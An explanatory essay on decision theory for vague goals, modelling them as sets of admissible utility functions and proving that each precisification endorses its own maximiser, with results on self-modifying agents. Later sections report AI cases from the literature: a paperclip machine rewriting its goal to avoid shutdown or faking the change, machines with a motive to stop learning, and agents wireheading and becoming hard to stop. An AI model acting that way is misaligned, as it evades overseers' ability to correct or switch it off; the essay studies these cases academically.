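# Why every admissible precisification of a vague goal endorses being sharpened to itself

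## Vague goals, sharpening and replacement

A vague goal settles some choices and leaves others open. A farmer who wants "a good harvest" has reason to prefer more grain and more fruit to less of both, but her goal may not fix how much fruit would make up for a lost tonne of grain. Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and values bear on choices, has a well-developed account of how people with such goals might choose between ordinary options, such as two crops. A less familiar problem arises when an agent can choose its own future goal. The farmer might decide once and for all how much fruit a tonne of grain is worth, leave the question open, or replace her goal with a different one, such as growing tulips.

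An agent's successor is the future self whose goal the agent is choosing. There is a short argument that an agent with a vague goal may give its successor any acceptable precise version of that goal, but has reason to refuse a goal outside that range. The argument relies on a mathematical model of vague goals that extends the standard model of precise ones.

### Utility functions and completeness

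The standard model describes a precise goal with a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every outcome and a higher number to an outcome the agent prefers. Many options have uncertain results, and for these the theory uses expected utility: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the products. For an option L that leads to outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ,

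EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Expected utility theory holds that a rational agent prefers the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes it as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, which is about choosing good means to one's ends.

Utilities represent strength of preference as well as order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with three holidays. In its example, someone likes Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4. The 0 and 1 are conventional, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number,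 or adding the same constant to each, changes no preference.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that an agent's preferences fit some utility function in this way whenever they satisfy four axioms. Transitivity requires that an agent who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, leaves the agent's ranking of them unchanged. Continuity rules out infinitely large differences in value. Completeness requires that, for every pair of options, the agent either prefers one to the other or regards them as exactly equal.

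Vague goals violate completeness. To take another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that everyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. Whether they must depends largely on what a preference is. If preferences are simply patterns of choice, they are automatically complete, since the agent has to choose something. But most philosophers think of a preference as a judgment that one thing is better than another, and a person can lack such a judgment without making a mistake.

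### A set of functions in place of one

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a version of utility theory that drops the axiom. He considered completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the theory's axioms (quoted in Duarte (2026), *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe—Aumann Representation*) and found it hard to accept even as an ideal. One of his examples was a person who prefers a cup of cocoa to a 75–25 lottery between coffee and tea, and prefers the lottery when the odds are 25–75, but is unwilling to name the odds at which she would switch.

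Aumann kept a single utility function and weakened what it means. If the agent prefers p to q, the function gives p the higher number, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. Nobody could therefore work back from the function to the agent's gaps. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, avoided this loss of information by using a whole set of functions, U. The agent likes p at least as much as q exactly when every function in the set gives p at least as high an expected utility:

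p ≽ q if and only if E_p(u) ≥ E_q(u) for all u in U.

A 2002 copy of the paper, under the pen name Manolo, contains the proof. The theorem assumes that the preference relation is transitive and reflexive (each option is at least as good as itself) and that the space of outcomes is compact (a technical condition that every finite list of outcomes meets). Such a relation satisfies independence and a slightly strengthened continuity axiom if and only if some closed, convex set of continuous utility functions represents it. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members. Von Neumann and Morgenstern guessed in 1944 that a theory without completeness would need a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", but did not develop the idea. The conditions are weaker still for choices without probabilities. Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*,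 found them "surprisingly weak" unless the set of utility functions must be finite.

The mathematics does not specify what the functions represent. Dubra and colleagues mention coalitions, in which each function belongs to a different member. With a vague goal, there is only one agent, and each function is a utility function that makes her goal precise in an acceptable way, much as one might sharpen "tall" to "over 180 cm" or "over 182 cm". Philosophers of vagueness call this an admissible precisification, so these functions are called admissible, and the admissible set U contains all of them. When every function in U puts A above B, A is better according to the goal. When they disagree, it is indeterminate which is better. In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson defends this reading of hard comparisons, while conceding that it has not been popular.

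### A plot of grain and fruit

Suppose the farmer's plot yields x tonnes of grain and y tonnes of fruit, and that soil and labour limit the harvest to

x² + y² ≤ 100.

She could grow 10 tonnes of grain and no fruit, or 8 tonnes of grain and 6 of fruit, or any other mixture within the limit. Each way of making "a good harvest" precise corresponds to an angle θ, which fixes the weights on the two crops:

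u_θ(x, y) = x cos θ + y sin θ.

At 45° the weights are equal. At 30° a tonne of grain is worth 1.73 tonnes of fruit, and at 60° it is worth 0.58. Let the admissible set contain every angle from 30° to 60°. The farmer's goal then specifies only that a tonne of grain is worth between 0.58 and 1.73 tonnes of fruit.

A goal like this still settles a good deal. Compare 7.07 tonnes of each crop with 10 tonnes of grain alone. The function at 30° scores the mixed harvest 9.66 and the grain 8.66; at 60° the scores are 9.66 and 5.00. Every function in between agrees as well, since each is a weighted average of the two extreme functions, apart from a positive multiplier that affects no ranking. (The multiplier also explains why a bare list of angles can stand in for a convex set. Manolo shows that adding all such averages and multiples to a set of functions leaves the preference it represents unchanged.)

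Other comparisons stay open. Take a grain-heavy harvest of 8.66 tonnes of grain and 5 of fruit, and a fruit-heavy one with the quantities reversed. The function at 30° scores the grain-heavy harvest 10 and the fruit-heavy one 8.66, and the function at 60° reverses the scores. This is different from a tie. If the two harvests were equally good, adding 100 kg of fruit to the fruit-heavy one would make it better, but the function at 30° would still score it only 8.71 against 10. Aumann's single function loses this distinction between an open comparison and a tie. The function at 45°, taken alone, scores both harvests 9.66, so the added fruit would put the fruit-heavy one ahead.

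Now consider a successor that acts on the function at angle φ. It will choose the harvest that scores highest at φ, which is 10 cos φ tonnes of grain and 10 sin φ of fruit, the point where the edge of the circle lies furthest in the direction φ. To find what this harvest is worth at some other angle θ, put it into the formula for u_θ:

10 cos φ cos θ + 10 sin φ sin θ = 10 cos(θ − φ).

So the value of a successor depends only on how far its angle lies from the angle that does the scoring. For three of the admissible functions the values are:

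| Function that scores | Successor at 30° | Successor at 45° | Successor at 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 10.00 | 9.66 | 8.66 |
| 45° | 9.66 | 10.00 | 9.66 |
| 60° | 8.66 | 9.66 | 10.00 |

Comparisons along a row show how a single function ranks the successors. Saying that a function "prefers" or "endorses" a successor is shorthand for these rankings. Comparisons between rows need more care, because each function has a best score of 10 only if its weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and that scale is a choice.

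### Four options for the successor

The farmer can sharpen her goal to a single admissible function u, so that her successor acts on u alone. If she sharpens to 45°, her successor will grow 7.07 tonnes of each crop and value a tonne of each equally from then on. Decision theorists have long studied whether such completions exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them follow Richard Jeffrey in holding that incomplete preferences are rational only if the agent could fill the gaps without breaking the other rules of rationality. This requires only that filling the gaps be possible, so an agent can meet the requirement and still wonder whether to fill them, and with what.

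She can also narrow the goal to a smaller set, say from 40° to 50°. Her successor would then have a vague goal with fewer gaps. The original set leaves open whether 7.07 tonnes of each crop is better than the grain-heavy harvest, because the function at 30° favours the grain-heavy harvest. The smaller set settles the comparison, since every function between 40° and 50° favours the even mixture. Karni and Vierø have developed measures of this sort of difference and use them to define when one set of preferences is "more incomplete than" another.

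A third possibility is to stay vague and pass on the whole range from 30° to 60°. The successor must still plant something, and where the admissible functions disagree, it may choose arbitrarily. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, discuss a similar choice, in which a person must say which of two chatbot answers is better when she finds them incomparable. She may choose one today and the other tomorrow. A machine that learns her preferences from her choices, on the assumption that she can always compare, will model her as irrational.

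Finally, the farmer can replace her goal with a function v from outside the admissible set. A successor at 0° would care only about grain and grow 10 tonnes of it. Replacement can be as drastic as in the tulip example or as slight as a move to 29°. Both count as replacement because v is not an acceptable way of spelling out "a good harvest", however close it comes to one that is.

### Omohundro's argument for protecting a goal

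The best-known argument about choosing one's future goals comes from work on artificial intelligence. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in a conference volume in 2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems will try to protect their utility functions from change. Whatever its present goal, a system that judges changes to itself by that goal will expect a successor with another goal to pursue that other goal, usually at the expense of the present one. In a 2008 talk on the paper, posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave an example in which an arsonist gives the goal of burning books to an agent that loves them. The changed agent would destroy what the original valued. He allowed a few exceptions, including goals that refer to the agent's own stored utility function.

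This reasoning doesn't depend on the agent being a machine, so it would apply equally to the farmer if she had a precise goal. With a vague goal, she has no single utility function to protect, so the reasoning has no starting point. Omohundro noticed this difficulty. A machine meant to play both chess and checkers has to work out how to weigh one against the other, and he expected such systems to first clarify their goals and turn them into one utility function, then protect that function. He did not say which weighting the machine should choose, or whether its unclarified goal gives it any reason to prefer one.

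Omohundro expected systems to clarify their goals because later changes to a system can serve its present goals only if those goals are clear. The farmer could meet that demand by recording the whole range from 30° to 60°. Omohundro separately expected agents to end up maximising a single utility function because irrational preferences leave an agent open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles at her own expense. But an admissible set generates transitive preferences, which cannot be circular. The farmer instead lacks a comparison between some options, a problem the three-city example does not address.

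Whether a change sharpens a goal or replaces it depends on the goal the agent starts with. Omohundro's later *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) describes a robot that wants only to play chess and resists a change that would add checkers, because it would then play less chess. That change would replace the robot's goal. For a robot with a vague goal that already covers both games, adopting a definite weight for checkers could sharpen its goal. Omohundro's argument gives the first robot a reason to resist, but it doesn't settle what the second should do.

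### The self-endorsement argument

The natural way to extend the argument is to apply it to each admissible function separately. Any function u in U can be used to score the possible successors by what they would bring about. Under conditions that the proof has to spell out, u ranks a successor that maximises it at least as high as any other. We can call this self-endorsement. In the farmer's case, the value 10 cos(θ − φ) is greatest when φ equals θ, so the function at 30° ranks the successor at 30° first, the function at 60° ranks the successor at 60° first, and the same holds for every angle between them.

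One apparent conclusion is that an agent may sharpen a vague goal to any admissible function, meaning any function that makes the goal precise in an acceptable way. Each such function u ranks sharpening to u at least as high as anything else the agent could do. The farmer could settle on 30°, 45° or 60°, and her choice would rank at least as high as any alternative on some acceptable version of her own goal. But the argument also needs a decision rule for agents whose admissible functions disagree, one that permits an option whenever some admissible function ranks it first.

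The other conclusion concerns replacing the goal with a function from outside U. Let v be such a function, and suppose it would lead to different choices. By self-endorsement, each admissible function ranks the successor that maximises it above the successor that maximises v. For example, if v is the grain-only function at 0°, its successor scores 8.66 on the function at 30°, 7.07 on the function at 45° and 5.00 on the function at 60°, while each of these three functions gives its own successor 10. So, according to the argument, all the admissible functions reject v. On a common theory of vagueness, a statement that holds on every admissible precisification is true, even if its words are vague. On that theory, the farmer's goal would reject the grain-only successor outright, even though the goal does not settle what a tonne of grain is worth.

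## Why each utility function prefers a successor that maximises it

Both conclusions rest on self-endorsement. The proof takes only a few lines, but it relies on several assumptions about the successor.

### The proof for a single choice

Suppose the successor will make one choice from a menu X. For the farmer, X contains every harvest within the limit x² + y² ≤ 100. A successor that maximises u picks an option x_u, and a successor that maximises v picks x_v. We want to know which option scores higher according to u.

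The function u scores only harvests, not the goals of whoever grows them. Two successors that grow the same harvest therefore get the same score, and the successor that maximises v scores exactly u(x_v). This assumes that the farmer doesn't value having a particular goal for its own sake, and that her goal affects the world only through what she plants. (The second assumption would fail if a neighbour paid her to become fond of fruit.) Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, states similar assumptions formally for AI agents. Hudson calls a goal "basic" if it places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has, and also assumes that the same action has the same effects whichever goal the agent holds.

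The successor that maximises u picks whatever scores highest by u, so u(x_u) ≥ u(x) for every x in X. This requires that a best option exists. A finite menu always has one, and so does the farmer's plot, because harvests on the edge of the circle are possible. If the limit were x² + y² < 100, she could improve a little on any harvest, so none would be best. The successor must also be able to find the best option and carry it out.

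Since both successors face the same menu, x_v is itself one of the options in X. Putting it in place of x gives

u(x_u) ≥ u(x_v),

which is self-endorsement.

The argument holds however the other successor chooses, because its pick comes from X whether it maximises an admissible function, maximises an inadmissible one or tosses a coin. The argument also holds whether or not u is admissible. A function that assigns value only to tulips also ranks its own maximiser first, so self-endorsement alone can't show that a goal is worth adopting.

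### Several possible choices

A real successor will make many choices, and the farmer can't foresee all the menus. Let D₁, …, Dₙ be the decision problems her successor might face, and μ₁, …, μₙ their probabilities, which must not depend on the successor's goal. If s(D) is the option that successor s picks in problem D, the successor's score by u is

μ₁u(s(D₁)) + … + μₙu(s(Dₙ)).

In every problem, the successor that maximises u picks an option that scores at least as high on u as any other, so its total score is at least as high as any other successor's. When the options have uncertain results, the same reasoning works with expected utilities, provided that the farmer and her successor use the same probabilities.

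The preference is strict when the other successor has a positive probability of making a choice that u ranks below the best. A difference in goals alone does not make it strict. Suppose a seed shortage leaves only two possible harvests, 10 tonnes of grain or 10 tonnes of fruit. The function at 30° scores them 8.66 and 5.00. Successors at 30° and 20° would both grow grain, so in this case they are equally good by the function at 30°.

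Now let the shortage have a probability of 90%, with a 10% chance that the whole range of harvests is available. The successor at 30° scores

0.9 × 8.66 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.794,

and the successor at 20° scores

0.9 × 8.66 + 0.1 × 9.85 = 8.779.

The gap is small, but the preference is now strict.

### How much another successor loses

Regret measures the gap. Write h(u) for the best value that u can reach on the menu. The regret of u when the successor maximises v is

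R(u,v) = h(u) − u(x_v).

Self-endorsement means that R(u,v) is never negative and that R(u,u) is zero. In the farmer's case, with the full range of harvests available, h(u) is 10 for every angle. If u has angle θ and v has angle φ, the regret is therefore 10 − 10 cos(θ − φ). The table gives the scores needed for this subtraction.

| Function that scores | Successor at 0° | Successor at 20° | Successor at 30° | Successor at 45° | Successor at 60° |
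|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 8.66 | 9.85 | 10.00 | 9.66 | 8.66 |
| 45° | 7.07 | 9.06 | 9.66 | 10.00 | 9.66 |
| 60° | 5.00 | 7.66 | 8.66 | 9.66 | 10.00 |

The proof establishes only which successor comes first in each row, and the order of the rest can be surprising. The successor at 20° scores higher than the one at 45° under the function at 30°, even though 45° is in the admissible set and 20° is not.

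Regret is also small when the successor is close by. For the function at 30°, regret is 1.34 for a successor 30 degrees away, 0.15 for one 10 degrees away, and only 0.0015 for one at 29°, about the value of 1.8 kg of grain. The function at 30° strictly prefers its own successor to the one at 29°, but only very slightly.

A general bound explains why a slightly different goal can't do much damage. Suppose u and v never differ by more than ε on any option. Then

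u(x_u) ≤ v(x_u) + ε ≤ v(x_v) + ε ≤ u(x_v) + 2ε,

where the middle step holds because x_v is the best option by v. So the regret is at most 2ε. The bound can be very loose. The functions at 29° and 30° differ by up to 0.17 on some harvests, which would allow a regret of 0.35, over two hundred times the actual figure.

Researchers in operations research use the same quantity for a different purpose. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017) consider planners who must choose a route before they know the travel times, so they take the route with the shortest predicted time. The loss is the true travel time of the chosen route minus the shortest true travel time available. This is R(u,v) with the true times as u and the predicted times as v, and with the signs reversed because shorter times are better. *Smart predict-then-robustly-optimize* (2026) calls this loss "decision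 regret".

If several options tie for best by v, the definition doesn't specify which of them is x_v. Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest assuming the worst of them, as measured by the true costs. If we assumed the best instead, a prediction that every road takes no time would look perfect, since all routes would tie and the best one would be among them. Similarly, all harvests tie for a successor that cares about nothing, so if x_v were the best of them by u, that successor would have zero regret whatever u was. So where v has ties, x_v should be the tied option that is worst by u.

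If you multiply all the predicted costs by the same positive number, the planner still picks the same route. Likewise, multiplying v by a positive number leaves R(u,v) unchanged, while multiplying u by a positive number multiplies R(u,v) by that number.

### A theorem about agents that can change themselves

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned Omohundro's argument for protecting a goal into a theorem. At each step, their agent does something in the world and chooses the policy it will follow at the next step. A policy is a complete rule for choosing actions, and the agent can switch to any policy at any step. Choosing a new utility function is one way of choosing a new policy. The agent adds up the utility of all future steps, multiplying the weight of each successive step by a discount factor γ between 0 and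 1 so that later steps count for less.

The theorem concerns what Everitt and colleagues call realistic agents. A realistic agent predicts how its changed self would behave, and it judges the results by the utility function it has now. If such an agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts also makes choices that are optimal by its original function. (Agents that judge the future by their future utility function, or that don't foresee the effects of changing themselves, have no such guarantee.)

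The proof goes forward one step at a time. Suppose the agent has chosen optimally so far and considers a new policy that would respond badly to some observation. Because the agent assigns every possible observation a positive probability, the bad response makes the expected value of switching strictly lower than that of keeping the original policy, so an optimal agent won't switch. This is the same strictness condition as in the farmer example, with observations in place of menus.

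One of their examples is a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its interface. It could type a certain command to replace its utility function with one that gives the maximum score whatever happens. A realistic agent would leave the command alone, because its later self would no longer care which moves it made and would win fewer games.

The theorem needs an assumption much like the one about the farmer's neighbour, namely that neither the agent's utility nor its beliefs about what it will observe next depend on which changes it has made to itself. The theorem also does not rule out a new policy with terrible instructions for situations that the agent's own actions never bring about. These instructions do no harm, since the agent never has to follow them.

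Everitt and colleagues improved on a result in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). By their account, Hibbard had shown only that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unchanged. That result allows other optimal policies to change themselves, perhaps for the worse, and Everitt and colleagues note that it holds even for agents that don't foresee the effects of such changes. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. A realistic agent may still rewrite itself, for instance to compute faster, but only in ways that leave its choices equally good by its original utility function.

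The guarantee depends on the agent optimising perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study agents that accept a small shortfall ε from the best available value. From step t onwards, such an agent can lose as much as ε/γ^(t−1) in value, where γ is the discount factor. This possible loss grows exponentially with t until it equals everything the agent could have gained, because discounting makes a disaster in the distant future count for so little today that it fits within the accepted shortfall.

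A slightly wrong utility function is much less dangerous for an agent that optimises perfectly. If the function is off by at most ε at each step, the agent loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), however often it changes itself. This bound is the 2ε bound from above multiplied by the sum of the discount weights, 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

### A theorem about choosing how to choose

Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025), in *Choosing How to Choose*, prove a similar result that doesn't involve self-modification. They consider someone who doesn't know which decision she will face and must settle in advance how to make it. She might be leaving instructions for a stockbroker, or appointing a proxy whose habits she knows. A picking strategy selects one option from each decision problem, and its utility is the utility of the option it selects.

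Let p be her probabilities for the possible states of the world, and μ her probabilities for the decision problems. Proposition 2.3 shows that a strategy that maximises expected utility under p in every problem also has the highest expected utility overall, under p and μ. Proposition 2.5 shows that any strategy with a positive probability of picking a suboptimal option has strictly lower expected utility overall. So two optimal strategies can differ only in how they break ties, or on a set of problems with probability zero.

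These propositions assume that the decision she faces carries no information about the world. But it may carry some. For example, a merchant's offer of unusually cheap fruit to the farmer's successor may signal a glut. Proposition 2.7 drops the assumption. The best strategy is then to update one's probabilities on the decision problem and maximise expected utility with the new ones. All three propositions still require that the state of the world doesn't depend on which option one chooses.

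Their proof scores the pick within each problem and then averages over the problems, just like the farmer's. The averaging step fails for some rival theories of choice. Pettigrew and colleagues describe an investor who can take £1 million for sure or buy a risky stock, which pays £5 million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. She might prefer the stock if she faced this choice directly. But suppose she has only an 11% chance of facing it, and will otherwise receive £1 million anyway. Telling her stockbroker to take the sure £1 million would then guarantee her that amount. If she is averse to risk in a certain way, she will want him to take it, even though she would buy the stock if she were choosing herself. This can't happen under expected utility theory, because the £1 million she receives if the choice never arises adds the same amount to the value of both instructions.

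Propositions 2.3 and 2.5 fix the utilities and let a rival strategy use different probabilities. With a vague goal, the probabilities are fixed and a rival successor may use a different utility function. The same proof works whether the rival picks a worse option because of its beliefs or because of its values, since it needs only one score for each option in each problem, used both to choose an option and to judge the choice. The expected utility calculated from p and u is such a score.

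In the farmer's case, the two kinds of difference are interchangeable. The function at 30° weights grain at 0.87 and fruit at 0.50. Dividing both weights by their sum gives 0.63 and 0.37, which could also be the probabilities of two states of the world. Someone who assigned the states those probabilities would rank bets that pay x in the first state and y in the second exactly as the function at 30° ranks the harvests.

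An example in Pettigrew's *Lecture 4* (2025) illustrates the strict preference. Verity thinks a tennis player has a 1/3 chance of winning. Someone will offer her a bet that pays £10 if the player wins, at a price she doesn't yet know, with all possible prices equally likely. If she maximises expected utility, she will want to delegate the decision only to another expected utility maximiser who also puts the chance at 1/3. A delegate who put it at 1/2 would pay up to £5 for the bet, but Verity thinks it is worth only £3.33.

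The same happens when the farmer is offered fruit in exchange for grain. Under the function at 30°, giving up a tonne of grain lowers utility unless it brings at least 1.73 tonnes of fruit, but a successor at 45° would accept anything over 1 tonne. If the offer is 1.2 tonnes, that successor will accept it, which lowers utility by 0.27 under the function at 30°.

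## When a goal does not endorse being kept

The proof assumes that every successor faces the same menus and gets the same results from the same choices, and that one fixed function scores all of them by expected utility. If any of these assumptions fails, a function may rank a different successor above the one that maximises it.

### Goals that other people can see

Suppose the farmer's neighbour loves fruit and can tell what she values. He offers her 6 tonnes of grain if she becomes someone who cares only about fruit. This fruit-only successor, at 90°, would grow 10 tonnes of fruit and receive the grain. The function at 30° scores this 5.20 for the grain plus 5.00 for the fruit, or 10.20 in all. Its own successor gets no gift and scores 10. The functions at 45° and 60° give the fruit-only successor 11.31 and 11.66. Every admissible function ranks the fruit-only successor above its own, even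 though a goal of fruit alone lies outside the admissible set.

The gift has to depend on her goal, not just her crop. If the neighbour gave grain to anyone who grew only fruit, a successor at 30° could plant fruit, collect the grain and also score 10.20. Every successor would have that same extra option, and the proof would still apply. When the gift depends on the goal, successors no longer all have the same options, so the proof doesn't apply.

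*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes many cases like this. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and the thesis holds that in any environment almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal.) In the paper's main story, a machine cares only about paperclips, and its programmers consider switching it off because they fear it will one day turn them into paperclips. It could promise to look after them, but once it was safe from them it would have no reason to keep the promise, and they would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' wishes. This change scores higher under the original function, because a machine that is switched off makes no paperclips.

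Miller and colleagues argue that the machine can't simply adopt the behaviour that produces more paperclips and keep its old function, because the programmers respond to the function itself. Changing the function is therefore part of the best behaviour. Such a change will usually make sense only if the machine cares how others treat it and they can at least partly observe its function. A machine would have little reason to change if it were far more powerful than everyone around it, or if it could fake the change without being caught.

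A visible goal can also backfire. An agent that would hate to receive less than $80 of a shared $100 will probably get $80 from an ordinary opponent, but two such agents will never agree and will both get nothing. Or suppose an attacker spares strong castles, destroys weak ones, and raids the surrounding fields if he can't tell which kind he faces. A defender who visibly cannot lie will say her castle is strong if it is, so her silence reveals a weak one. If the attacker knows that she can lie, he learns nothing from what she says, and she loses only the fields.

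A series of goal changes can end badly by an agent's original goal even if each change is an improvement by the goal the agent has at the time. Suppose the paperclip machine and a machine that wants thumbtacks become allies, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both products. They then meet a powerful third machine that wants as many thumbtacks and as few paperclips as possible, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. By their shared goal, the extra thumbtacks from joining it could outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The paperclip machine would then oppose the only thing it originally valued. It could have guarded against this by including in its second goal a large penalty for any further change that was bad by its first.

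In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000 in a clear box, and puts $1 million in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take the closed box alone. Causal decision theorists recommend taking both boxes, since by then the choice can't affect what is in them. But as Pettigrew and colleagues point out, if the agent can take a pill before the prediction is made, and the pill will make it take only the closed box, these theorists should recommend the pill, even at a price. The pill changes a decision rule rather than a utility function, but it breaks the same assumption as the neighbour's gift, because how the successor is disposed to choose affects which menu it will face.

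### Goals that refer to the present

An agent can also want to change its goal when nobody else is involved. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an agent that divides the value of money t days from now by 1 + t. On Tuesday it can take 16 or wait until Wednesday for 30. On Monday it values the 16 at 16/2 = 8 and the 30 at 30/3 = 10, so it wants its Tuesday self to wait. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 30/2 = 15, so it takes the 16.

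The agent has kept the same formula, but the formula now gives the same dates different weights. On Monday, money received on Tuesday is weighted by 1/2 and money received on Wednesday by 1/3. By Tuesday the weights are 1 and 1/2. So the Monday function ranks a successor that maximises it first, but a successor that only inherits the formula maximises something else. To preserve its Monday weights, the agent has to change the formula. Miller and Yampolskiy solve this by dividing by 1 + t + m, where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, the two options are again worth 8 and 10, and the agent waits.

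Economists usually avoid the problem by multiplying value by a constant δ for each period of delay. Waiting a day for a reward then always reduces its value by the same proportion, so the agent ranks its options the same way on Monday and Tuesday. Most other ways of discounting the future don't have this property. An agent that uses one of them may still leave its function alone if it can control its successor in some other way, such as arranging a penalty for taking the money early. Ulysses did something similar when he had his crew tie him to the mast before they passed the Sirens. He expected that he would want to do something he judged bad beforehand, and he couldn't prevent the desire, so he made sure he couldn't act on it.

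Learning can create the same conflict. In some proposals for AI, a machine starts with a rough utility function and replaces it as it learns more about what people want. Everitt and colleagues warn that such a machine will have a motive to stop learning if it judges the future by its present function. A machine with the fixed goal of doing whatever its teacher turns out to want would not have this motive, because learning would change only its beliefs about the teacher.

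### Agents that score their successors wrongly

Everitt and colleagues' theorem about self-modifying agents covers "realistic" agents, which predict how a changed self would behave and judge the results by their present utility function. The paper also defines two other kinds of agent, each of which gets one of these steps wrong.

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the function it will have then. If the farmer did this, her successors at 0°, 30° and 60° would all score 10, because each would grow the harvest it values most. Her present goal would have no advantage over the others. She could raise the score by multiplying all her weights by 100, though this would not change any of her choices. In the agents that Everitt and colleagues study, utility at each step lies between 0 and 1, so a hedonistic agent does best by adopting a function that always returns 1. Its total is then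 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. For the same reason, a hedonistic chess player would use the bug that lets it give itself the maximum score, and could then play any moves at all. Everitt and colleagues suggest that, in the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to enjoy its score and might be hard to stop.

An ignorant agent uses its present function but wrongly assumes that its present policy will make all its later choices, whatever changes it makes to itself now. If the farmer at 30° reasoned like this, she would expect a successor at 0° to plant what she would plant, and would score that successor 10 instead of 8.66. Everitt and colleagues prove that an ignorant agent assigns the same value to a plan whichever modification it includes. It is therefore indifferent to modifications that would ruin it. Designers who assume that a machine's actions affect only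 the outside world will typically build an agent of this kind.

These failures don't count against self-endorsement as a claim about u. The function at 30° still ranks the successor at 30° above the one at 0°, even if the farmer has miscalculated or used a different function. But the failures do show that having a utility function isn't enough to make an agent protect it. The agent must also use that function to judge what its successors would actually do.

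### Attitudes to risk

Some theories of rational choice reject expected utility because it leaves out certain attitudes to risk. The investor in *Choosing How to Choose*, who would buy a risky stock herself but wants her stockbroker to take a safe £1 million, shows how such an attitude can turn an agent against its own way of choosing. Her broker has an 11% chance of facing the choice, and the company that issued the stock has a 1/11 chance of failing. Multiplying these probabilities gives her prospects under each instruction:

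| Instruction | Choice arises, company fails (1%) | Choice arises, company survives (10%) | Choice doesn't arise (89%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe £1 million | £1m | £1m | £1m |
| Buy the stock | £0 | £5m | £1m |

These prospects come from a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer the first row. But if the last column paid nothing in either row, many of the same people would prefer the second row, since a 10% chance of £5 million then looks better than an 11% chance of £1 million. No utility function can produce both preferences under expected utility, because the last column adds the same expected utility to both rows.

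Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows them. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. An agent with r(p) = p² is risk-averse, because squaring reduces the weight of uncertain improvements.

Suppose the investor uses r(p) = p², and let £0, £1 million and £5 million have utilities 0, 1 and 2. If she faces the choice herself, the safe option is worth 1 and the stock is worth

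(10/11)² × 2 = 1.65,

so she buys the stock. Now she writes the instruction. Telling the broker to play safe is worth 1, and telling him to buy is worth

0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.990.

She wants the broker to play safe. The stock has the higher ordinary expected utility in both cases, 1.82 to 1 and 1.09 to 1. The risk-weighted comparison changes because the 89% chance of £1 million alters the weights on the other outcomes. The weight on the rise from £1 million to £5 million falls from 0.83, when she faced the choice herself, to 0.01.

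She might instead play safe when facing the choice herself. Pettigrew and colleagues then create the opposite conflict by letting her receive nothing if the choice doesn't arise, because with Allais's preferences she will tell the broker to buy. They trace the problem to the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option shouldn't change their ranking. An uncertain menu is such a mixture, since the agent will either face the two options or get the third. So if a mixture reverses an agent's preference, there is some uncertainty about menus under which the agent wants its successor to choose differently than it would itself.

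Defenders of these theories can object that Pettigrew and colleagues picked the 11% and the £1 million to cause trouble, since most people are unsure which of a wide range of choices they will face. Pettigrew's *Self-recommending decision theories* (2022) tested a broader case, with two equally likely states and two options per choice. Every combination of utilities from 0 to 22 was equally likely. An agent with r(p) = p² preferred a successor with r(p) = p^1.5, an agent with an exponent of 1.5 preferred one with 1.4, and so on down to 1.1. Later calculations with Campbell-Moore and Konek covered many other distributions, and in each the agent preferred some other way of choosing to its own, but there is no general proof yet.

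Pettigrew and colleagues conclude that a theory that advises against using itself can't be correct. In *Embracing self-defeat in normative theory*, Fullhart argues that self-defeat alone is not enough reason to reject a theory. Self-endorsement fails for the investor on either view, because it depends on how she ranks the brokers, not on whether she is right to rank them that way.

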